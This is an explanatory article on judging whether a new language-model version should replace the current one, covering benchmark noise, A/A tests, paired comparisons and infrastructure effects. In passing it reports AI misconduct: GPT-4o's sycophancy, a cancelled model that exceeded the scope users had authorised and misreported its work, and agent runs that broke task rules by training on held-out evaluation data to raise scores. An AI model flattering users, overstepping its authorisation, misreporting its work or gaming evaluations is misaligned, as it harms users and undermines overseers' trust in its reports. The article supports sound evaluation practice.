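# Deciding whether to release a new AI model version when benchmark gains are within noise and behaviour may have got worse

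## How a new version is judged before release

The developer of a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, periodically replaces the version people are using with a newly trained one, sometimes under the same name. ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before each replacement, the developer has to compare the candidate, the model it proposes to release, with the current version.

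Comparing a candidate with the current version often gives an unclear result. The candidate scores a point or two higher on maths or coding tests, a gap that could be due to luck, but someone who has spent a week talking to it thinks it has got worse in a way the tests don't measure. A better average can easily hide a regression, which is anything the candidate does worse than the current version. The company's next step should depend on which checks it runs, what each can catch, and a little statistics.

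### What an update changes

New training changes the model itself. OpenAI starts from a base model that has already learned from a large amount of text, trains it on good answers from people or other models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model answers a prompt, reward signals score the answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how these signals are weighted, so changing the weighting alone can produce a noticeably different model.

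A company can also leave the model itself unchanged and edit its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. This is a convenient fix because it needs no training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists system prompts among the company's means of steering a model away from flattery. The company can also change a setting, such as how much randomness there is in the model's word choice or how long it reasons before answering. Settings are easy to overlook, but they affect scores. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in draft guidance that higher reasoning effort can inflate performance, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. A candidate that reasons for longer than the current version may score higher simply because it uses more computation.

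In OpenAI's process, an update often bundles many minor adjustments. Developers test each one on its own, combine them into a single model, and then evaluate that model for launch. If they tested five changes only in combination and the coding score dropped, they couldn't tell which one to remove. Combining the changes before the launch evaluation saves expert time and experiments on users, both of which are scarce, and few people want an assistant that changes slightly every week.

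Good test results for individual changes do not guarantee a good result for the combined model. Suppose each of five changes makes flattering replies one percentage point more common. A test of ordinary size will miss each shift, but the combined model will flatter in five more replies in every hundred. Changes can also interact, as when a new reward signal weakens an older one that was suppressing a bad behaviour. OpenAI believes something like this happened in its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it began withdrawing within days. Ten changes make 45 pairs and more than a thousand possible combinations, too many to test, so the combined candidate has to go through every check again.

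### The four kinds of check

OpenAI described those checks in May 2025, in the same account of the GPT-4o update. It listed offline evaluations first, which run the model on fixed collections of prompts, without any users. OpenAI's cover maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. A benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts with a rule for marking the answers, and its score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Developers can repeat these tests as often as they like and give the old and new versions the same questions.

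Pre-release tests can reveal only the problems that somebody thought to test for. In spring 2025 OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. OpenAI's description also includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. A well-chosen test can also be run incorrectly. In the change log of its safety report on a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) corrected the results on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Even a correct score is only a stand-in for usefulness, as OpenAI acknowledges. Princeton researchers ran 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs and reported the results to NIST in *NIST benchmark reliability*. They call their findings preliminary, but consistent with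 a growing number of field reports of a gap between how AI agents perform on benchmarks and how they perform at work.

Expert spot checks cover some of that ground. People who know the Model Spec well spend a lot of time with each candidate and judge whether it feels helpful, respectful and in line with the rules. OpenAI informally calls these "vibe checks". An expert can notice a fault that no one predicted and follow it up immediately, which a fixed list of prompts does not allow. But spot checks cannot establish how often a fault occurs. Someone who reads 200 conversations has about a two-in-three chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 500. Experts also struggle to name what they have noticed. The AI newsletter Interconnects remarks that it can be very hard to pick out what is off about an odd model, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. It feels riskier still when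 the opposing argument is backed by quantitative results.

Safety evaluations test whether the model meets a fixed bar. By OpenAI's account, its evaluations mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For its most capable models, the company added tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to make the model misbehave. Evaluations with this emphasis can easily miss harm that nobody intends, such as when a model encourages a well-meaning person to make a terrible decision.

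OpenAI's last step was to run small A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare what they do. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers side by side, and patterns of use. This is the only stage where people use the candidate for their own problems. NIST includes field testing with human users in its own evaluation programme because it can reveal effects that nobody knew of in advance, according to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. But users reward what they like, so a person who enjoys flattery may well press thumbs-up. A small test is also unlikely to pick up harm that is rare or slow to appear.

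Of these four, OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning that a failure would stop the launch. Even among these, it used tests for deception and for hallucination (confident statements that the model has made up) more to track progress than to block a launch. It weighed all the other results by judgement, and in April 2025 it gave users' approval more weight than experts' unease. OpenAI later promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even where it had only rough measurements or expert opinion to go on. This would make behaviour a release gate, the release-engineering term for a check that a candidate must pass before it reaches users.

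### Reading a small difference

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the candidate gets 52 right while the current version gets 50. Users will ask other questions, so the company wants to know how the two versions would do across the whole range of similar questions. A 2026 NIST publication, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is measured on the fixed set, from generalized accuracy, which covers the broader population of similar questions. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise treats the questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population, and the evaluation as an experiment subject to chance error like any other.

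The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, for each version. If the company drew a new set of 100 similar questions, the score would be within 5 points of its true value about two times in three. The difference between the versions includes the error in both scores, so its standard error is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, which is larger than the candidate's 2-point gain.

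A 95% confidence interval expresses this as a range. It extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, which here gives a range from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 16. If many experiments were run and an interval computed this way for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This does not mean that this particular range has a 95% chance of containing it, although people very often read it that way. A review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that this misreading and several like it are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

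Statistical significance depends on how often a test like this one would show a gap of 2 points or more, in either direction, if the two versions were equally good. Here that would happen roughly four times in five, so the gap is no evidence that either version is better. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. In practice, this is nearly the same as checking whether the 95% interval excludes zero.

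Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. It is forgotten more often than the other concepts, and it may matter most for release decisions. If the candidate were truly 2 points better, this 100-question test would show a significant difference only about 6% of the time. It would detect a true loss of 5 points about 11% of the time, and a true loss of 10 points, which users would surely notice, about 29% of the time. Detecting a 2-point gain 80% of the time would require about 9,800 questions per version. Fewer are needed if both versions answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right, because the developer can then compare them question by question.

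Real benchmarks usually have more than 100 questions, but often still too few to distinguish a small gain from noise. With 3,000 questions, the interval around a 2-point gain still runs from about −0.5 to +4.5. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, likewise states that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is frequently within the noise. On small benchmarks, the standard error formula is itself suspect. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts the usual method for benchmarks with thousands of examples but advises against it below a few hundred. For example, the formula gives a model that scores 100 out of 100 a standard error of zero, as though it could never get a question wrong.

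### Two questions and two errors

A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to check both whether it is better and whether it is worse anywhere that matters, because it can be both. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, after internal tests. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness". But it fell short on staying within the scope of what users had authorised and on telling them accurately what work it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on both of those evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala). An average over the three measures would not have shown that the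 model had improved on one and got worse on the other two.

A finding of "no significant difference" does not settle either question. In the 100-question example, the interval includes both a 10-point gain and a 10-point loss, so the test rules out neither. Suppose a test with 10,000 questions finds a gain of 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +1.6. That result is not significant either, but it makes a loss of more than about one point implausible, which all but rules out serious harm. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to common misreadings of this kind.

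If a company's rule is to hold back any candidate with a statistically significant regression, the easiest way to pass is to run a test too small to detect one. The company needs to set the largest loss it would accept and collect enough data to rule out a larger one, which is the idea behind non-inferiority testing.

One mistake, wasteful but usually bearable, is to release a version that looked better only by luck. The company then pays for a rollout, outside programmers may have to rework software they had tuned to the old version, and everyone risks unknown regressions, all for no improvement.

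The company can also fail to notice that a new version really is worse. Users suffer most of the harm, and they suffer it first. OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so a fault that harms one user in ten thousand would harm 50,000 people a week. Few of them can compare the new version with the old one, and someone whom the model has talked into a bad decision may never learn that a previous version would have argued against it. The company's reputation suffers later, if the fault becomes public.

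Companies have an incentive to release a candidate because holding it back hurts them immediately. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that users responded to OpenAI's cancelled launch by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer event. Jackson concludes that governments, not companies, should decide whether such models are safe enough to release. This is easier to accept for a model that exceeds its authority and misreports its work than for a routine change of tone, although the GPT-4o update was also meant to be subtle.

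Standard statistical practice also tends to favour release. The 5% threshold limits how often a developer finds a difference that does not exist, so in a check for regressions it limits how often the developer holds back a harmless candidate. It does not limit how often the developer misses a real loss, which depends on the test's power, and so on how much testing the company is willing to pay for. With 100 questions, a true 10-point loss would go undetected about seven times in ten.

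## Measuring how much a score moves when the model has not changed

Before testing the candidate, a company can run an A/A test to measure how much a score varies by chance alone. It runs the current version on the benchmark twice and compares the results as if they came from two different models. Because the model is the same both times, any gap between the scores must have another cause.

Suppose the benchmark has 500 coding tasks, and the current version solves 55.4% of them on Monday and 53.8% on Tuesday. Two runs are too few to show how much the score varies, so the company runs the benchmark eight more times. The ten scores average 55%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, which is the typical distance of a single run from the average. The gap between two such runs is typically √(1.2² + 1.2²), or about 1.7 points. If the candidate were identical to the current version, one run of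 each would still differ by 2 points or more about a quarter of the time.

The test also checks the company's statistics and test setup. With the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons of a version with itself should be statistically significant. If five in twenty are, either the error bars are too narrow or there is an unnoticed difference between the runs, such as a busier server or an updated marking script.

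### What repetition can reduce

Both sides of an A/A test answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be unusually easy, both scores rise together and the gap between them stays the same, so the test cannot detect this kind of luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the two kinds of luck separate names. Prediction noise arises because a model answers the same question differently on different runs. Data noise arises because the benchmark holds one finite sample of the questions that its makers could have asked. Their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

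total variance = data variance + prediction variance

In symbols, let A(x, ε) be the model's score on question x, where ε stands for the random draws behind one particular answer. Then

Var_{x,ε}[A] = Var_x[E_ε[A]] + E_x[Var_ε[A]]

The first term on the right measures how much the model's average score varies from question to question. The second is the variance in its scores on repeated answers to the same question, averaged over all questions.

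Suppose the current version always solves 200 of the 500 tasks, never solves 150, and solves the remaining 150 half the time. Its average score is 55%. A task it solves half the time has a variance of 0.25, and the other tasks have none, so the prediction variance is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives 1.2 points, the spread the company saw in its ten runs. The data variance is 0.1725, which gives 1.9 points. The two variances add up to 0.2475, or 2.2 points, which is what the standard formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives for 55% on 500 tasks. The formula therefore covers both kinds of noise, while the A/A test measures only prediction noise, which is the smaller of the two here.

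Averaging over K runs divides the prediction variance by K but does not change the data variance. With ten runs, prediction noise falls from 1.2 points to 0.4, but total noise falls only from 2.2 to 1.9. Even a thousand runs would barely lower it further. To reduce data noise, the company needs more questions.

Repetition is a better use of money than these figures suggest, because a release decision depends on the difference between two versions. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so most of the data noise cancels when a developer compares them question by question. Prediction noise does not cancel, because each version's random draws are independent of the other's. Wang measured both kinds across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise is typically larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the data standard error was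 usually less than half the prediction standard error. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on coding tasks, the data standard error was about a sixth of the prediction standard error, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total error to about a quarter. The coding result is more relevant to a release, because a candidate is often closely related to the version it would replace.

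The finding does not always hold. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, prediction noise was larger than data noise when the models' word choice was fairly random, but smaller when it was less random. The total noise hardly changed. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the proportions may differ on a test of flattery or tone, where the model grading the answers may add noise.

The spread in an A/A test is therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty in a score. A model that gave identical answers every time would show no spread, but if it beat another model 52 to 50 on 100 questions, that would still be weak evidence that it would do better on other questions. Data noise matters unless the company cares only about those exact questions. Wang's example is a driving test whose questions are public. A fixed list of customer tasks that must keep working is a similar case.

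### How far agents' scores move

Prediction noise is a particular problem for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a reported issue in real software and automated tests check the result. They ran three models whose weights anyone can download, each in two harnesses (programs that control what the model sees and which tools it can use) and at two temperatures (settings for how randomly the model chooses words). Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations made 60,000 attempts.

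The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, if two equally good versions were run once each, the candidate would score at least 3 points higher about 8% of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero did not help. One model, Qwen3-32B, still scored between 19.8% and 25.2%, although in theory a model is deterministic at temperature zero because it always picks the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). Computers round off when they add long lists of numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups incoming requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks.

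Everything the model writes depends on the tokens it has already chosen, so one different token can change the outcome of a run. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens while working on a fault in Django, a popular web framework. In one run, it then proposed searching for a particular class, looked inside a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it proposed checking the source code, searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

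If users will get the model at its recommended temperature, testing at zero can also give a misleading score. The average score of DeepSWE-preview, another of the three models, fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero.

Small differences between runs can grow larger on longer tasks. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a model scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another, although the software started in an identical state each time. Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides most of this variation. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs of one GPT-4 agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.49 points, but the tasks it solved changed considerably from run to run. That spread is a third of the median Bjarnason and colleagues found, which is a good reason for a company to measure its own noise instead of borrowing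 a figure.

A company will want to investigate negative flips, which are tasks that the current version solved and the candidate failed. In the 500-task example, two runs of the current version would disagree on about 75 tasks. Around 37 of those would look like negative flips, even though the model had not changed. An engineer who doesn't know this could waste days looking for the cause.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median level of noise, a developer needs about nine runs of each version to detect a 2-point gain 80% of the time, and 36 runs of each to detect a 1-point gain. Their calculation uses only the spread between runs on the same 500 tasks, so it leaves out data noise. Detecting a gain this way would show that the candidate is better at these tasks, but would not by itself show that it is better at coding in general.

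### When the better model loses

A single run of each version can also put them in the wrong order. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (September 2026) repeated one task many times. They gave an agent a working program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked it to improve the program. They scored each result on a million flights the agent had never seen. The score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scored 0.715.

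Three agents each ran 52 times on GLM-5.3 Flash and 52 times on its larger relative, GLM-5.3. Among runs that obeyed the task's rules, the larger model's programs scored 0.0091 higher on average. That gap was about seven standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Yet if a team had run each model only once, the smaller one would have scored higher 28% of the time. The figure was 15% with one agent, and 33% and 35% with the other two.

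Both results can be true because they concern different quantities. The larger model's advantage was 0.87 of the standard deviation of a single run. The difference between two single runs, one of each model, has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so the advantage is only about 0.6 of that standard deviation. If the differences are normally distributed, the larger model will score lower in about 27% of such comparisons. Averaging about 50 runs per agent reduced the noise enough to reveal the advantage. By the paper's approximation, about 21 runs of each model would have been enough to detect it reliably.

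A release team shouldn't apply the 28% to its own benchmarks, because it comes from one task and an average over 500 tasks smooths out much of the variation. The two models were also tested on consecutive days through a hosted service that could have changed in between, though a smaller comparison with overlapping runs found a similar gain. The team can still use the method of comparing the expected improvement with the standard deviation of a run.

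Ten of the 312 runs in the main part of the study broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Removing all ten cut the typical standard deviation from 0.0133 to 0.0107. A company running an A/A test should therefore examine its most extreme runs before treating the spread in scores as ordinary noise. The larger model's advantage also fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027 when the finished programs were tested on flights from the following year. The repeated runs had measured the advantage precisely, but only for the year that the agents had tuned their programs on.

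### When the computer changes the score

An agent's score also depends on the machine it works on. If the machine runs out of memory, the agent fails the task, however good the model is. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured the size of this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents.

Anthropic had noticed that its scores did not match the public leaderboard and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Each task ran in a container, an isolated software environment with its own memory and processing power. The benchmark specifies how much each task should get. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut the container down as soon as it used more, so a brief spike in memory could end a run that was going well. The leaderboard's system enforced this limit less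 strictly.

The company then ran one Claude model under six resource settings, ranging from exactly the specified resources (1x) to no cap, and kept everything else the same. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% without a cap. The model's score was 6 points higher without a cap than at 1x, a statistically significant difference.

The score did not rise in step with the fall in errors, though. Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40). Most of the tasks that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading towards a correct solution. Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes cannot account for all of the rise.

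Up to about 3x, the extra memory covers brief spikes in use, so the test becomes more reliable without becoming easier. Beyond that, it lets agents use methods that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. For example, one task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a standard set of data-science tools, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. The limit therefore affects whether the test rewards using little memory or making good use of a powerful machine. Either is reasonable to test, but a candidate could gain on one and lose on the other.

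The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. On Terminal-Bench, the effect was in the same direction for other Claude models, but its size varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other developers' models. It has noticed that scores shift with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but it has not measured this.

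Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher ceiling, close enough together that scores at the two levels are within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a ceiling of 3x. It appears to have followed this advice when testing Claude Mythos Preview, since the reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists a guarantee of 1x, a ceiling of 3x and five attempts at each task.

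This advice is weak where it says "within noise", because a small enough test will find almost any two settings within noise of each other. Anthropic reports a spread in scores of just under 2 points across the moderate settings, which is as large as the gain that many release decisions depend on. A ceiling of 3x is still sensible if a company applies it to both versions, because most of any remaining effect should then affect both.

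### Whether to doubt a lead of under 3 points

Anthropic uses these results to recommend, as a rule of thumb, scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 percentage points until the test configurations are documented and matched. It gets this figure by adding the spread of nearly 2 points from moderate differences in resources to the 1 to 2 points it gives for ordinary statistical uncertainty.

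This is a sound warning about other people's leaderboards, and perhaps too mild. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. That version of the benchmark has 66 tasks, each worth about 1.5 points, so the leader is about two tasks ahead of the third model. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, another leaderboard for the same benchmark, the top model has 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1. Snorkel AI describes the margin as variance between runs, which leaves out data noise. If the 66 tasks are a sample of the work that agents might do, the standard error of a single run at that score is about 5.9 points. Wang makes the same objection to the 2026 paper that presented Terminal-Bench, and calls its confidence intervals incorrect.

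The rule is a poor substitute for measurement when a company compares two versions of its own model. The company can run both on the same machines with the same limits, which removes much of the uncertainty that the rule allows for. No single threshold suits every comparison, because a 1-point gain may be solid with matched machines, several thousand questions and repeated runs, while a 5-point gain from one run of 66 tasks may not be.

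The rule is also about leads, and it would be a mistake to apply it to losses and ignore any under 3 points. The right response to a loss of that size is more testing.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 used the method

In August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team applied Anthropic's method to the whole benchmark. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, ran the calibration. The team ran the tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that would not affect the final scores. It also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the rest are caused by models refusing a task or exceeding their output limit.

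The larger budget puts agents under less pressure than tight limits would, so the benchmark tests their efficiency less. The increase was justified because it corrects a flaw in some tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the benchmark's reviewers, reports that agents had failed those tasks only because the budget did not cover the work.

Repairing a benchmark moves the scores of models that have not changed. By May 2026, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) had fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Eight of the tasks had given agents too few resources for at least one valid solution, and others had faults such as instructions that did not match the tests. The repairs raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by 12.1%, although neither the agent nor the model had changed. A company that compared its current model's score on the old benchmark with a candidate's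 score on the repaired one could mistake such a gain for a major improvement in the model.

Rankings held up much better than scores. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents before and after the repairs and found almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean no change). This is reassuring when choosing between very different models, but less so for a release, where the two versions may be only a point apart. It is safest to rerun both versions after any such change to the benchmark. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show when this is necessary. A change in the first number means users must rerun the agents, a change in the second means they need only regrade the old results, and a change in the third means the old scores still stand.

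### A procedure for the A/A test

The company should measure the noise before it sees any of the candidate's results, so that nobody is tempted to choose a convenient estimate. It can save money by keeping the result of every task as well as the total. If two runs of the same version disagree on a share d of n tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(d/n). In the 500-task example, d is 0.15, which gives 1.7 points, the same as the company got from ten runs. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate of prediction variance from run totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

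This shortcut assumes that chance affects each task independently. But a slow server can affect every task in a run at once, and this is visible only in the run totals, so the company also needs several runs on different days.

1. Hold fixed the benchmark version, the prompts, the harness, the marking method, the temperature and the reasoning effort, using the settings that users will get. Do the same for the hardware, the guaranteed and maximum memory, the time limits and the number of tasks running at once.
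2. Run the current version at least five times on the full benchmark, spread over different days and times. Use more runs if the gain that matters is no bigger than the spread.
3. Record the result of every task in every run, along with the settings, the date, the cost and the reason for each failure. Count infrastructure errors separately from wrong answers, and read the highest- and lowest-scoring runs for rule-breaking or faults.
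4. Calculate the spread both from the totals and from the task-by-task disagreements. If the totals vary clearly more, look for a cause that affects whole runs, and fix it before testing the candidate.
5. Write down the standard error of a difference between two runs and the usual number of apparent negative flips. Note beside them that neither figure includes data noise.
6. Run the candidate and the current version side by side under the same conditions, alternating between them so that a bad day on the servers affects both. Repeat the A/A test whenever the benchmark, the harness or the machines change.

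## Testing whether a benchmark gain is real

Once a company knows how much its scores vary by chance, it can test whether a candidate's gain would also appear on other questions of the same kind. In an invented example, the current version and the candidate each answer the same 500 questions once. The current version gets 350 right (70.0%) and the candidate gets 359 (71.8%), a gain of 1.8 points.

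The two percentages leave out how the versions did on each question:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current version right | 312 | 38 |
| Current version wrong | 47 | 103 |

The candidate fixed 47 questions and broke 38, which makes a net gain of nine.

### Two error bars for the same gain

If the company had only the percentages, it would have to treat them as independent measurements and combine their standard errors:

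√(0.700 × 0.300/500 + 0.718 × 0.282/500) = 0.029, or 2.9 points

The 95% interval around the gain would then run from −3.8 to +7.4.

A paired comparison uses the table. For each question i, let Dᵢ be +1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the current version is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean of these differences, D̄, is the gain of 0.018. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives its standard error as

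SE = √( Σᵢ(Dᵢ − D̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

When every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is almost exactly √((d − D̄²)/n), where d is the share of questions that only one version gets right. With d = 85/500, or 0.17, the standard error is √((0.17 − 0.018²)/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. The interval now runs from −1.8 to +5.4 points.

The error bar shrinks because most of the data noise cancels. The company gets this extra precision without running more tests, as long as it has kept the result of every question.

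The interval still includes zero, so the gain is not statistically significant. McNemar's exact test, which uses only the 85 disagreements, leads to the same conclusion. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out, questions that both models get right or both get wrong carry no information about which model is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 47 to 38 would occur about 39% of the time.

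A manager may prefer a probability. If the company starts by treating every possible split of the disagreements as equally plausible, these results give the candidate about an 83% chance of being better on this kind of question. That would be enough reason to switch if switching had no drawbacks and the versions were otherwise identical, but neither is true of a release. The 83% is also on the high side. If most earlier updates barely moved the score, the estimate should be closer to 50%.

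### How many questions a small gain needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* also gives a formula for planning a test. To detect a true difference δ, the number of questions should be

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The first factor depends on how much error the company will tolerate. For a 5% significance threshold and 80% power, it is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.85. In the second factor, ω² is the data variance of the difference between the versions, σ_A² and σ_B² are their prediction variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each version gives per question. With one answer each, the second factor is the variance of Dᵢ, which is 0.17. Detecting a true gain of 1.8 points therefore takes 7.85 × 0.17/0.018², or about 4,100 questions. Without pairing, it would take about 10,000.

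With only 500 questions, a true 1.8-point gain would produce a significant result about 16% of the time. The measured gain has to be at least 3.6 points to be significant in this test, so any significant gain would be at least double the true one.

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, assuming no prediction noise. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Detecting the same difference for the invented candidate, with one answer per question, would take about 1,500.

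The number of questions needed to detect a gap depends heavily on how often the two versions disagree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with 12,032 questions. The second and third models were 1.73 points apart, and detecting that gap would take 778 questions. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart, but detecting that gap would take 5,786 questions because their right answers overlapped much less. A release candidate often resembles the version it would replace, which tends to reduce the number of questions needed. However, four of the nine neighbouring pairs had gaps too small for the full benchmark to detect with 80% power.

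In Kotawala's study, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 other comparisons. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula is the paired one above.) General-purpose calculators can lead users to choose too few questions. Three of the five formulas and tools Kotawala checked give a sample size for unpaired groups, and multiplying it by one minus the correlation to allow for pairing gives about half the number needed. In one example, the result is 515 questions instead of 1,028.

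A benchmark paper can report the smallest score gap that the benchmark reliably detects. *PolyRoute* (2026), a twelve-language benchmark with 322 test items, reports that its top five systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of items. At its stricter 1% threshold, it can reliably detect gaps of 3.6 points between them. The largest gap between them is 2.8 points, which is too small to detect reliably at that threshold.

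### Asking each question ten times

New questions are expensive to write, so a company will often prefer to collect more answers to its existing questions. The A/A test shows how much this can help. Suppose two runs of the current version disagreed on about 59 of the 500 questions, and the candidate's answers vary just as much between runs. Prediction noise then accounts for 59 of the 85 disagreements, or about 70% of the paired variance of 0.17, which leaves 0.051 for data noise.

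Averaging ten answers per question reduces the variance from randomness in the model's answers from 0.119 to 0.012. The total variance per question is then 0.063, so the standard error over 500 questions is √(0.063/500), or 1.1 percentage points. A single answer to each of about 1,350 questions would give the same precision.

If the average gain stayed at 1.8 points, the interval would run from −0.4 to +4.0, which is still inconclusive. Even unlimited answers to these 500 questions would reduce the standard error only to 1.0 point, and a 1.8-point gain would not be significant because the interval would just include zero.

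The analyst should average the ten answers to each question and then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages, because ten answers to one question give little information about other questions. An analyst could easily treat the 5,000 answers from each version as 5,000 separate questions instead. The standard error would then appear to be 0.6 points, the interval would run from +0.7 to +2.9, and the gain would appear real.

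Lowering the temperature is no substitute for running each question several times. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness in the model's answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce that variance.

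Wang shows what pairing and averaging achieve together on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

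Pairing and averaging reduce different kinds of noise, which is why the two together do so much better than either alone.

The last column gives the smallest measured difference that would be significant. If the true difference were exactly that size, the test would miss it about half the time. For the test to detect a true difference 80% of the time, the difference has to be about 1.4 times as large, or about 16 points in the first row and 3 to 6 in the last.

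Wang also offers a shortcut for readers who have access only to published scores. They can use the standard error of one model's score as an estimate of the paired standard error, because the two are similar on many benchmarks. For the invented candidate, this gives 2.0 points, close to the true value of 1.8.

### Questions that come in groups

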